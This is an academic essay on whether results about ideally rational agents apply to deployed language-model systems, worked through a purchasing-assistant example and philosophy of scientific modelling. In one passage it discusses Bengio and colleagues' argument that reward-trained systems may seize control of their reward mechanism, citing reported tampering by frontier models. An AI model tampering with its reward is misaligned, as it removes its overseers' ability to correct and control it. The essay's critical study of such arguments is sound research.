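# Can an ideally rational agent stand in for a real AI system?

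## Ideal agents, deployed AI systems and the question of transfer

Rational choice theory studies what makes an agent's preferences and choices coherent. Economists built much of their discipline on it, scholars in law, sociology and cognitive science borrowed it, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it to describe machines that pursue goals. The theory centres on an ideal agent, whose preferences and choices satisfy all of its axioms. Many arguments about advanced AI systems are theorems about this agent or start from one. The systems that companies run, by contrast, have limited information and computing time, can give different answers to the same question, and can choose differently when a request is reworded. A theorem about the ideal agent therefore applies to such a system only if there is a further reason to think the conclusion holds for it.

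### Four axioms and a theorem

Preference, the basic notion, is a comparison between two options. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B. It strictly prefers A if it does not also rank B as high as A, and it is indifferent if the ranking holds both ways. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern applied this notion to lotteries, options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. Their conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses one by one, are these:

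1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers one to the other, or each to the other.
2. Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
4. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the agent's ranking of the two unchanged.

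Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility. For a lottery with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

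The preferences determine u only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so a·u + b represents them equally well for any a > 0 and any b.

Suppose an office needs a spare part. The best outcome is that it costs €40 and arrives in two days, the middle outcome is that it costs €50 and arrives in three days, and the worst is that it costs €40 and arrives in ten days. An ideal buyer is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the best and a 1/4 chance of the worst. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the middle outcome has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. A discount supplier charges €40 and delivers in two days with probability 0.8, and in ten days otherwise. This offer has an expected utility of 0.8, so the ideal buyer prefers it to the certain €50 order. If the probability of two-day delivery were only 0.7, the buyer would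 pay the €50. The choices don't depend on the scale. If the worst, middle and best outcomes have utilities 1, 4 and 5, the discount offer has an expected utility of 4.2 against 4 for the €50 order, and the buyer still takes the discount offer.

Many people violate the independence axiom in a way that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one ticket out of a hundred. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 and $2,400 on the other 66. In the second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The first choice implies that 0.34·u(2400) is greater than 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0), and the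 second implies the opposite. No utility function fits both choices, yet many people see nothing irrational in making them.

The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences and doesn't specify the process that produces them. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, therefore states the result in "as if" terms. An ideal buyer could choose its orders using a lookup table or a rule of thumb, as long as the orders form the right pattern. As Thoma points out in *Decision Theory*, the theorems show that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility, which doesn't rule out other descriptions. It takes further argument to show that the utilities correspond to anything the agent wants. The axioms also don't dictate which offers an agent should prefer, so a buyer that always favours the most expensive and slowest offer can satisfy all four.

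Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which few real buyers can do. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a longer list of axioms that imply a utility function and a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. His axioms require the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including some that nobody could carry out.

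What "utility" means matters a great deal once an agent violates the axioms. Thoma distinguishes realists, who think utility measures something in the agent, such as the strength of its desires, from constructivists, who think it is only a convenient way of representing preferences. For constructivists, an agent that violates the axioms has no utility function, so it can't be described as maximising utility imperfectly. Realists can still ask how far such an agent falls short, but they must explain what this quantity is and how anyone would find it in a piece of software.

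Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the same option. Suppose a buyer prefers offer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which violates transitivity. The cycle disappears if the first a is relabelled "a when the alternative is b" and the last "a when the alternative is c". If such relabelling is always allowed, transitivity rules nothing out. Thoma reports one remedy, from the philosopher John Broome, which counts two outcomes as different only if it is not irrational to strictly prefer one to the other. An offer's place in a list gives a buyer of spare parts no reason to prefer it, so under this rule a program that strictly prefers whichever offer comes first violates the axioms. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about what counts as a good reason, which the axioms do not supply.

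### The purchasing assistant

A purchasing assistant that runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and then to follow instructions, could take the ideal buyer's place. An office manager gives it standing instructions to keep costs down but order nothing that would arrive later than Friday. The assistant uses a search tool to get a list of offers that differ in price and delivery speed, then picks one and places the order.

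The deployed system falls short of the ideal buyer in many ways. It chooses only among the offers that the search tool returns, perhaps twenty out of several hundred. It has no reliable probabilities for late delivery. Its computing budget for each order is small, whereas exact updating of beliefs, as Levine notes, takes a great deal of computation, and the space of possible courses of action is exponentially large. The model can take in only so much text at once, and it has no access to last month's orders unless another component stores them. It usually samples its output from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same list may produce different orders. The sequence of the offers or a supplier's positive wording may also affect its choice. The ideal agent has none of these limits, though theories of bounded agents include some of them.

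Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, grants that limited computing resources also constrain AI agents, but suggests that these agents may resemble the textbook *homo economicus* more closely than people do. This is partly because modeling AI agents excludes human beings, and with them the human aversion to gambles with unknown odds. But excluding human beings does not necessarily exclude that aversion from a language model, which is trained on human writing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the output of such a model, when the input text states a goal, as a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. If they are right, the model may well reproduce human departures from the axioms.

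It is also unclear what counts as the agent. It could be the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the model under one set of instructions, or the whole system with its tools. Levine writes an agent's policy as π(a | h), a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action a given the history h of everything the agent has observed and done. Choosing where the agent's boundary lies means deciding what belongs to π and what belongs to h.

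If the weights are the agent, the manager's instructions are part of h, as one more observation. When the same weights serve one office that wants the cheapest part and another that wants the fastest, they will favour the cheap offer in the first and the fast offer in the second. These choices contradict each other if we ignore the instructions. The weights have consistent preferences only if we count "cheap when the instructions ask for cheap" as a separate outcome, which is the relabelling move again.

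If the agent is the model under one set of instructions, the instructions become part of π, and the agent could sensibly prefer a cheap option to a fast one. This reading fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that a model that has learned only the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but that further training, or a goal in the input text, can make it so. However, such an agent cannot place an order, because it only produces text.

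A deployed system is an AI system in actual use, including its weights, instructions, tools and sampling settings. This whole system can place orders, and its choices may be better or worse behaved than the model's. A tool that discards all but the three cheapest offers removes many chances for inconsistency. Majority voting over repeated runs may make the choice more stable, but it can also introduce inconsistency. If three runs rank the offers a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, each ranking is transitive, but the majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The office relies on the whole system, so a laboratory that tests only the bare model has not yet tested the assistant.

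### The transfer argument

A transfer argument is an inference from "the ideal agent does X" to "the deployed system does X, or tends to do X". Written out, it has three premises:

1. In situation S, the ideal agent does X.
2. The deployed system is similar to the ideal agent in respect R.
3. Similarity in respect R preserves X: in S, whatever resembles the ideal agent in that respect also does X, or tends to.

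Premise 1 can usually be settled by proof, and the disputes are about premises 2 and 3. Measures of inconsistency, tests of language models and arguments from competitive pressure bear on premise 2, since they concern how alike the ideal agent and the deployed system are. Theorems about near-optimal agents, whose expected loss relative to the best available option is at most a stated amount ε, bear on premise 3. So does most of the philosophy of idealisation, which studies whether a given falsehood in a model undermines a given conclusion.

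Both premises must use the same likeness R, and a likeness that is easy to establish may preserve few of the ideal agent's properties. Suppose an assistant chooses between pairs of offers from a set of twenty, which gives 190 possible pairs. It agrees with an ideal buyer's strict ranking in every pair but one: it picks the worst offer over the best. The two therefore match in 99.5 per cent of pairs. If X is "has no cycles in its preferences", the conclusion fails. The assistant prefers the best offer to each of the eighteen in the middle, each of those to the worst, and the worst to the best, which makes eighteen three-offer cycles. If X is "loses little on average", the conclusion carries over when all pairs come up equally often, because the assistant gives up the difference in utility between best and worst only once in 190 choices on average. It fails if a supplier discovers the exception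 and presents that pair every time.

Bengio and colleagues make a transfer argument with much larger stakes, about systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores the system's actions. Premise 1 is that, under assumptions they call mild, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward takes control of the mechanism that issues the reward. They then judge it plausible that a real system with enough intelligence and scope for action would do the same, and they point to weak forms of such tampering by frontier models in engineered scenarios. The relevant R seems to be something like "trained to maximise reward, and good at planning". The experiments they cite give the conclusion some support, because they show that systems far from the optimum can tamper. But they do not establish that tampering becomes more likely as a system gets nearer to the optimum, and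 premise 3 requires something like that.

### Prediction, prescription and design

The ideal agent has three uses in work on AI, and each requires something different of the argument. Predicting what an assistant will do requires all three premises, where X is a piece of behaviour. The prediction can allow for error, as does a model of human choice, common in machine learning, in which people are only more likely to choose the better option. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people also err systematically, which random noise does not capture. Likewise, if the assistant favours the first offer in the list, adding noise to a model of an ideal buyer will not predict its orders.

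When the ideal agent is used prescriptively, it serves as a standard for how the assistant should choose. An assistant that violates independence is then making a mistake, which doesn't refute the standard, so the argument doesn't have to show that the assistant and the ideal agent are alike. It replaces premise 2 with the claim that a system with the assistant's limits ought to choose as the ideal agent would. Thoma observes that expected utility theory could be right about which choices are rational and still be a bad guide, if most agents are poor at working out expected utilities and do better with simple rules. For example, an assistant with two seconds for each order may make better purchases by taking the cheapest offer with delivery by Friday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that rational agency requires expected utility maximisation.

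The ideal agent can serve as a goal for designers. Naudé quotes the computer scientists Parkes and Wellman, who wrote in 2015 that AI researchers aim to build "a synthetic homo economicus". This goal is not a reliable guide to how the resulting system will behave. Even though reinforcement learning puts an explicit objective into the training, a system can learn something other than the objective its designers wrote down. Bengio and colleagues describe a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Designers may also want to build something other than an ideal agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally and fit no single utility function. Premise 2 would be false of such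 systems by design.

Bengio and colleagues also consider whether a system that falls short of the ideal is an agent at all. On the classical account, a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs and utilities and maximised expected utility. Real actors do this only approximately, but they write that this "should not bar us from considering it an agent". They instead tie agency to three properties that come in degrees, namely affordances (the range of actions open to the system), goal-directedness and intelligence. The purchasing assistant is a modest agent by that test, since it can place orders, its instructions give it a goal, and it knows something about suppliers.

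This seems right as an account of the word "agent", since a definition that only the ideal agent met would apply to nothing. But a system can be an agent without the theorems about ideal agents applying to it, and "approximately" doesn't specify which quantity should be close to the ideal. The assistant might approximate the ideal buyer by losing little on each order, by agreeing with it in most pairs, or by seldom violating an axiom, and the twenty offers show that it can do well on one of these and badly on another. None of the three properties in the account measures consistency either. If the assistant had a larger budget, more suppliers and better knowledge of delivery times, it would count as more of an agent, even if its preferences contained as many cycles as before.

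## What makes a model represent its target

A transfer argument uses the ideal agent as a model. Someone reasons about the ideal buyer, because that is tractable, and draws a conclusion about the purchasing assistant. The assistant is the target, the real system the reasoner wants to learn about. Philosophers of science have long asked what connects a model to its target, mostly with examples from physics, biology and economics. Their answers bear on what kind of similarity premise 2 should claim and what that similarity could preserve.

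### Representing and representing accurately

A model can represent something and still be wrong about it. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, imagine a shipbuilder who has no plans of a ship and uses an empty barrel as a model of it. When the ship comes into view, the barrel turns out to have the wrong shape, but it was still a model of that ship, though a bad one. The "plum pudding" model likewise gets the atom's distribution of charge wrong, but it is still a model of the atom.

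Nguyen and Frigg separate the Semantic Question of what makes a model represent its target from the Accuracy Question of what makes the representation accurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* calls the first the constitution question and notes that it has received the most attention. Much of the literature therefore addresses a question that a transfer argument can almost take as settled.

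Representation in the thin sense is easy to achieve. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) discusses, hold that a salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar as long as someone stipulates that it does. Critics reply that the users of a scientific model must also be able to reason from it to claims about the target, and nobody learns anything about Madagascar by examining a salt shaker. This stronger requirement is also easy to meet, because the claims don't have to be true. Anyone who derives a prediction about the assistant from the ideal buyer has used the ideal buyer as a model of the assistant. The dispute over a transfer argument is about whether the model is accurate, so the argument isn't supported by the fact that decision theory "applies to" AI systems in this sense. Nor is it weakened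 by the claim that the theory isn't about real systems because they violate its axioms.

Accuracy comes in degrees and depends on what the model is for. Nguyen and Frigg point out that an error of five millimetres is negligible in an architect's model but egregious in a prediction of how far a molecule extends. Navigators still use Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which predicts where the planets appear in the night sky fairly well but gets their orbits wrong. Similarly, the ideal buyer might be good enough for forecasting an office's yearly spending but useless for finding out whether a supplier can manipulate a single order.

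Engineers make models of ships that are never built, and many arguments about advanced AI also concern systems that don't exist yet. This raises a further difficulty, because two things can be similar only if both exist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes about models of the ether. A claim that the ideal agent resembles some future AI system is therefore a forecast about what developers will build, and it needs the same kind of evidence as other forecasts.

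### Similarity in stated respects and degrees

One natural view is that a model is accurate if it resembles its target. In 1988 the philosopher Ronald Giere made this view usable by pairing the model with a theoretical hypothesis, which is the user's claim that the model and the target are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. He later added the user's purpose to the account. For the assistant, the hypothesis might be that when two offers differ only in price, the assistant and the ideal buyer choose the same one in at least 95 per cent of cases, which is close enough for drawing up next year's budget.

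This hypothesis can be false, so Giere's account allows for bad models. His respects correspond to R in the transfer argument, and stating them is a clear improvement on "the assistant is roughly rational". But Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, complains that Giere gives few details about how similarity depends on context or how to evaluate judgements of similarity. It is also unclear what to do with a model that matches its target well in one respect and badly in another.

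Weisberg develops his own account around Thomas Schelling's 1970s model of racial segregation. Dimes and nickels on a chessboard stand for two groups of residents. Each resident wants at least 30 per cent of its neighbours to belong to its own group, and moves to the nearest empty square if fewer do. The board starts with a random arrangement and ends up segregated. Philadelphia is also segregated by neighbourhood, but its streets do not form a perfectly regular grid, and its residents almost certainly do not all have the same simple utility function. Weisberg wants to explain how we could learn about a city like Philadelphia from such a board.

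He first divides features into attributes and mechanisms. Attributes are the states of a system and the patterns in them, such as clusters of residents. Mechanisms are the rules that take the system from one state to the next, such as the rule for moving house. He then scores similarity using a method from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who had used it to describe people's everyday judgements of similarity. Features that two things share raise the score, and features that only one of them has lower it.

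The modeller begins by listing the features that matter, which Weisberg calls the feature set. Mₐ and Tₐ are the attributes on this list that the model and the target have, and Mₘ and Tₘ are their mechanisms. If every feature counts once, the similarity of model m to target t is

The similarity between a model m and its target t can be measured as the proportion of all their attributes and mechanisms that they share, S(m, t) = (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ|) / (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ| + |Mₘ − Tₘ| + |Tₐ − Mₐ| + |Tₘ − Mₘ|), where Mₐ and Tₐ are the sets of attributes of the model and the target, and Mₘ and Tₘ are their sets of mechanisms.

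The bars stand for the number of features in a set. Mₐ ∩ Tₐ contains the attributes that the model and target share, Mₐ − Tₐ those that only the model has, and Tₐ − Mₐ those that only the target has. The sets of mechanisms are defined in the same way. The score is 0 if the model and target share no listed features and 1 if they don't differ on any of them.

Modellers usually care more about some kinds of mismatch than others, so Weisberg allows weights in two places. Each of the six terms can have its own coefficient, which depends on the goal of the modelling. The weighting function f also gives each feature a weight, which is one by default and higher for the few features that seem especially important to the modeller. With coefficients θ, ρ, α, β, γ and δ, the numerator becomes θf(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ), and the denominator is the numerator plus αf(Mₐ − Tₐ) + βf(Mₘ − Tₘ) + γf(Tₐ − Mₐ)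 + δf(Tₘ − Mₘ).

A modeller who wants a complete replica keeps all six terms and aims for a score of 1. Schelling wanted much less, namely to show that some plausible mechanism could produce segregation. Weisberg calls this how-possibly modelling. It sets every coefficient except θ and α to zero, which leaves

|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| / (|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ|).

### Scoring the purchasing assistant

Suppose an analyst compares a model, the ideal buyer, with its target, the purchasing assistant, on five features. The order in which offers are listed affects the assistant's choice only when one offer is cheaper and the other is faster. The assistant's language model samples its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

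| Feature | Kind | Ideal buyer | Purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the cheaper of two offers that arrive on the same day | Attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Passes over offers that arrive after Friday | Attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Is indifferent to the order of listing | Attribute | Yes | No |
| Looks up each offer in a table of utilities | Mechanism | Yes | No |
| Samples its answer token by token | Mechanism | No | Yes |

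With equal weights, two shared features and three unshared ones give a score of 2/5 = 0.40. An analyst who only wants to know whether some weighing of price against speed could produce the assistant's orders uses the how-possibly formula, which ignores mechanisms, and gets 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Suppose the office then learns that suppliers can pay for a place at the top of the search results. Indifference to the order of listing now matters much more. If the analyst counts this attribute five times and still ignores mechanisms, the score falls to 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

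The assistant and the ideal buyer are the same in all three calculations. The numbers differ because the analyst had a different purpose for each. So a statement that an AI system is "67 per cent similar" to an ideal agent is hardly informative about the system without the list of features and their weights.

Weisberg thinks this dependence is a virtue. On his account, similarity depends on the properties of the model and the target and on the modeller's intentions, and it ought to change when those intentions do. The formula can also help people who agree on the facts find out why they disagree about a model. If an analyst gives a score of 0.67 and a manager gives 0.29, they can trace the disagreement to the weight on a single attribute, and then argue about whether suppliers really can pay for a higher place on the list. But the score then reflects a judgement about relevance, and a transfer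 argument requires a reason for that judgement.

### Objections to similarity

Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity is too easy to find, since any two things are alike in some respect. In Nguyen and Frigg's example, a mug on a desk and a dog in its bed are both in East London. There is also no neutral way to rank likenesses. Given a green square, a red square and a red circle, no pair is obviously more alike than the others. W. V. O. Quine concluded that mature sciences dispense with similarity altogether.

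Giere and Weisberg answer that only relevant features count, which handles the cases of the mug and the dog. But the score still depends on how the analyst lists the relevant features. The analyst could replace "passes over offers that arrive after Friday" with five attributes, one for each day from Saturday to Wednesday. The shared features would then number six instead of two, and the equal-weight score would rise from 0.40 to 6/9 = 0.67. Removing the utility table would instead raise the score from 0.40 to 2/4 = 0.50, and there is a decent case for removing it, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require an ideal agent to consult any table. To rule out such changes, the analyst needs an argument about which features the conclusion depends on, and the formula cannot provide one.

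Mauricio Suárez, like Goodman before him, raises a different objection, that similarity is symmetric but representation is not. If the ideal buyer is similar to the assistant, then the assistant is similar to the ideal buyer, but the assistant does not represent the ideal buyer. Suárez adds that if similarity made a model represent its target, a dissimilar model would not represent its target at all, so the shipbuilder's barrel could not count as even a bad model.

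These objections succeed against similarity as an answer to the Semantic Question. Giere can escape them only by letting the user's hypothesis specify which thing represents which. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is mainly the user's intentions that make the model represent its target. The objections do little to weaken similarity as a standard of accuracy, because once someone has decided which thing is the model, it doesn't matter that the target also resembles the model.

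Weisberg's measure need not be symmetrical. Tversky's subjects judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea, and he designed his formula to allow for such judgements. The how-possibly formula gives the ideal buyer a score of 2/3 as a model of the assistant. If the roles are reversed, the assistant scores 2/2 = 1 as a model of the ideal buyer, because it has no listed attribute that the ideal buyer lacks. The assistant gets this perfect score even though anyone can steer it by rearranging a list, because the formula leaves out attributes that only the target has.

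All of this assumes that it is clear when two things share a feature, which Khosrowi (2018) disputes in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*. Suppose the ideal buyer always passes over offers that arrive after Friday and the assistant passes over 97% of them. If sharing a feature requires an exact match, the two do not share this one, and the equal-weight score drops from 0.40 to 1/5 = 0.20. Khosrowi points out that most models, including many that scientists use successfully, are idealised or approximate and would do badly by this standard.

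One remedy, which Wendy Parker suggested in 2015, is to let the shared feature be having a value within some interval around the target's true value. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the assistant and the ideal buyer again share the Friday attribute, and the score returns to 0.40. The tolerance depends on how much error the user can accept, so an office that can accept three late parts in a hundred can set a wider one than a hospital that can't.

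Intervals also require a quantity, so Nguyen and Frigg doubt that they will help with qualitative features. As an example, they mention how difficult it is to put a number on how "rational" an agent is, and to use that number to measure how similar an agent that follows rational choice theory is to an imperfect human being. If there is no such number, "close enough to ideal" lacks a clear meaning when it refers to rationality as a whole. This doubt does not apply to narrower quantities. For example, an analyst can set a tolerance for how often the assistant picks a late offer without deciding what rationality in general is.

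Paul Teller holds that only the details of each case can determine what counts as similar. Khosrowi finds this unsatisfying because it leaves nothing general to say, and he proposes several kinds of similarity instead. Model and target may share one feature by being identical in it, another by being numerically close, and a third by having the same structure. Philosophers call sameness of structure isomorphism, which means that the elements can be matched one to one in a way that preserves the relations between them. For example, a buyer with a transitive strict ranking of three offers has a top offer, to which it prefers no other. A buyer that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has no such offer, so no matching can preserve the relation, and the two preference structures are not isomorphic. A single cycle is enough to break the match, so the assistant that agreed with the ideal buyer in 189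 of 190 pairs fails this test. The test is suitable for a conclusion about cycles but too strict for one about average cost.

The formula also adds up features one at a time. Fang (2017) objects in *Holistic Modeling* that scientists often judge the fit of a model as a whole. His example is maximum likelihood estimation, in which they look for the version of a model that makes the observed data most probable. All the model's assumptions contribute jointly to that probability, so the method doesn't assess each one separately.

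Suppose, for example, that the assistant favours whichever offer comes first. This habit makes it more like a thrifty ideal buyer if the search tool lists the cheapest offers first, but less like one if the tool lists paying suppliers first. No fixed weight for order-indifference is right in both cases. Weisberg's function f could in principle give combinations of features their own weights, but he restricts it to simple addition, on the plausible ground that no scientist could supply weights for every combination. Even the unrestricted version treats sets of attributes and sets of mechanisms separately, so it cannot give a weight to this combination of an attribute of the assistant and a mechanism of the tool. Fang's objection therefore holds, at least for systems made of interacting parts, which is a further reason to test the assistant together with its tools.

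Parker raised the objection that matters most for transfer arguments. She thinks Weisberg conflates the relation that makes models successful, the relation that generally holds between models and their targets, and the basis on which scientists judge one model more similar to its target than another. Weisberg has replied that he means to address all three. Parker objects that he has mainly described how scientists judge similarity, whereas modellers want to know which similarities are necessary or sufficient for a given goal.

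A weighted score can't answer that, because it lets features compensate for one another. In the example of the office that worries about paid placement, the ideal buyer scored 2/7. If the analyst discovers eight more attributes that the assistant shares with the ideal buyer, such as refusing duplicate orders and staying within the budget, the score rises to 10/(10 + 5) = 0.67, but suppliers can still get the order by buying the top place. Indifference to listing order is necessary for this purpose, and good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for its absence. The score would support premise 2 for some respect R, but premise 3 requires that R to preserve the conclusion. A list of necessary features, each with its own tolerance, would serve a transfer argument better than a total score.

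### Accounts that drop similarity

Some philosophers explain representation without appealing to similarity. Suárez describes it by what people can infer. He says that A represents B only if A's "representational force" points to B, meaning that using A directs an informed user's attention to B, and A allows specific inferences about B. He offers these as necessary conditions only and deliberately doesn't explain how the inferences work. The account handles error well, since an inference can be false. Gabriele Contessa objects that it doesn't explain why such inferences succeed. This is a serious gap for the ideal agent, because everyone already agrees that people draw inferences from it to AI systems, and the dispute is over which of those inferences to believe.

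Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord fill part of the gap. They hold that a model represents a target if and only if it yields scientifically justified answers to questions about the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, this requires that the conclusion answer a relevant question, that users have interpreted the model's elements appropriately, that measurements of the target supply the model's values, that the result follow from the model, and that nothing defeat the inference. Many arguments from the ideal agent do well on derivation because they rest on theorems, but they are weaker on measurement. An argument about the purchasing assistant seldom starts from utilities estimated from its orders. A finding that the assistant favours the first offer would defeat the inference to some conclusions and be irrelevant to others.

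Frigg and Nguyen explain the inferences through a translation. Their account is called DEKI, after its four elements. The model denotes the target. It exemplifies certain properties, meaning it has them and draws attention to them. A key translates these properties into a second set, which may be the same or quite different. The user then imputes this second set to the target, and the model is accurate if the target has these properties.

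The key on the London Underground map associates light blue with the Victoria line, although nothing about that line is light blue. A shipbuilder's key is mathematical. Suppose a builder tows a 1:100 model through a tank to find out how powerful an engine the ship needs. The model produces the same pattern of waves as the ship only if speed scales with the square root of length, so the builder tows it at 2 knots to represent a ship travelling at 20 knots. Wave resistance scales with the cube of length, so the builder multiplies the model's wave resistance by a million. Towing the model at the ship's speed would give the wrong answer.

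A defender of similarity will say that the hull and the waves have the same shape in the model as in the target, and that the scaling only secures that likeness. Nguyen and Frigg concede that these likenesses play a part, but reply that "similarity" is a label attached to the whole procedure afterwards, which conceals what the builder has to know. Their reply seems right, and it applies to agents too. When an argument relies on the ideal agent, it is useful to ask what rule turns a fact about the model into a claim about the system.

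James Nguyen applied this approach in 2020 to toy models, which are extremely simple and heavily idealised. If accuracy is similarity, each deliberate falsehood in such a model is an error. Nguyen thinks the right key can yield true claims from a false model. In Schelling's checkerboard model, residents with a mild preference for their own group inevitably end up segregated. The key weakens this claim by turning inevitability in the model into susceptibility in the target, and specific features into more general ones. The translated claim is that a city whose residents have a weak preference about their neighbours' race is susceptible to segregation. This can be true of Philadelphia even though nobody there moves house by Schelling's rule.

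DEKI does not rule out bad keys. Millson and Risjord object that it does not distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. The shipbuilder's key is trustworthy because fluid mechanics supports it.

### A key for the ideal agent

A key that attributed every property of the ideal agent to a language model unchanged would be a poor one. It would imply, for example, that the assistant is indifferent to the order in which options are listed, which a few trials could refute. More promising keys translate the agent's properties into weaker claims about the language model.

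Nguyen's treatment of toy models suggests a key that turns "the ideal agent does X" into "the deployed system is susceptible to doing X". Bengio and colleagues' argument about reward tampering fits this pattern, and the translated claim is that systems trained on reward are susceptible to tampering with it. Such a claim can be true even if the model and the system differ in many ways. It is also hard to refute, because a system that never tampers may just not have been in the right circumstances. To give the claim content, its proponents would have to say which circumstances bring out the behaviour, and how often.

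Schelling's result is robust in a way that arguments about ideal agents often are not. Weisberg reports that segregation persists when researchers change the residents' utility functions, the updating rules, the neighbourhood sizes or the spatial layout, so the outcome does not depend on any one of the false assumptions in the original model. A theorem that holds only if an agent satisfies every axiom exactly does depend on a false assumption, and the susceptibility key would then be a guess. Even Schelling's result does not establish why Philadelphia in particular is segregated, and he offered it only as a possible mechanism.

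A numerical key would turn preferences into frequencies. The noisy model of choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise can serve as one. It gives the probability that the assistant takes offer A over offer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(EU(A) − EU(B)))),

where k is a number that the analyst estimates from the assistant's past orders. A large k means that even small differences in utility nearly always decide the matter. Take the discount offer with an expected utility of 0.80 and the certain €50 order with 0.75, which the ideal buyer ranks in that order without exception. If k is 20, the assistant takes the discount offer about 73 per cent of the time.

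This key fails for an assistant that favours whichever offer is listed first, since it predicts 73 per cent in either order. The analyst can repair it by adding a bonus, say 0.10, to the first offer's utility. The key then predicts that the assistant will take the discount offer about 95 per cent of the time when it is listed first and about 27 per cent when it is listed second. These predictions may be good, but only the 0.05 difference between the two utilities comes from the ideal buyer. The analyst sets k and the bonus by observing the assistant, and for this pair of offers the bonus has a larger effect than the utility difference.

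The rule for scaling speed holds for ships of every size, and the shipbuilder can look it up before towing the first model. Nobody has an equally general theory connecting an ideal agent's utilities to a language model's choices. An analyst who estimates k and the bonus for one assistant has a key only for that assistant, under one set of instructions and one sampling setting. Sampling that favours the most likely tokens more strongly would tend to raise k, and different instructions could change the bonus, so the office would have to repeat the trials after either change.

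## Kinds of idealisation and models of bounded agents

Schelling's chessboard model deliberately misrepresents Philadelphia. Philosophers call such a falsehood an idealisation, and they classify idealisations by the reason for introducing them. That reason determines what someone has to check before trusting the conclusion of a transfer argument. No purchasing assistant is perfectly rational, but it isn't obvious which kind of idealisation the assumption of perfect rationality is.

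### Distortions to remove and distortions to keep

Weisberg describes two important kinds of idealisation in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). A Galilean idealisation, a notion that goes back to the philosopher Ernan McMullin, simplifies a problem to make it tractable, and scientists expect to remove it later. A minimalist idealisation can stay, because the modeller wants to keep only the causes that make a difference to the outcome. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, gives Weisberg's example of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Theorists often explain the law by assuming that gas molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but gases at low pressure behave as if they didn't, so theorists use the assumption to mark collisions as irrelevant.

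The frictionless plane is a classic idealisation. A block on a frictionless slope of 30 degrees accelerates at g·sin 30° = 4.9 metres per second squared. If the slope has a friction coefficient μ, the acceleration is g(sin 30° − μ·cos 30°), which is 4.48 for μ = 0.05 and 4.82 for μ = 0.01. The frictionless answer is about 9 per cent too high in the first case and 2 per cent too high in the second. On a slope of one degree, however, a block with μ = 0.05 stays where it is, though it would slide to the bottom without friction. Anyone who knows the formula for friction can work out where the idealisation is safe.

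Perfect rationality would be an equally good Galilean idealisation if it had a counterpart to μ, which would require a quantity that measures how far an agent is from the ideal and a law that connects this quantity to what the agent does. The number of offers the assistant reads might measure one of its limits, but there is no obvious measure of its sensitivity to wording, let alone of all its limits together. As a minimalist idealisation, perfect rationality implies that the assistant's limits do not affect the outcome in question. This is plausible when two offers differ only in price, but false when a supplier has paid to appear at the top of the list.

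Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, borrows from Alan Musgrave three ways to justify a distortion in a model. The modeller may think its effect is negligible, may restrict the model to cases where it is negligible, or may need it because the problem is too hard without it. An argument about advanced AI can use the second justification by covering only systems so capable that their limits hardly matter. This restriction justifies the idealisation, but anyone who applies the argument to a particular system must then show that the system is that capable.

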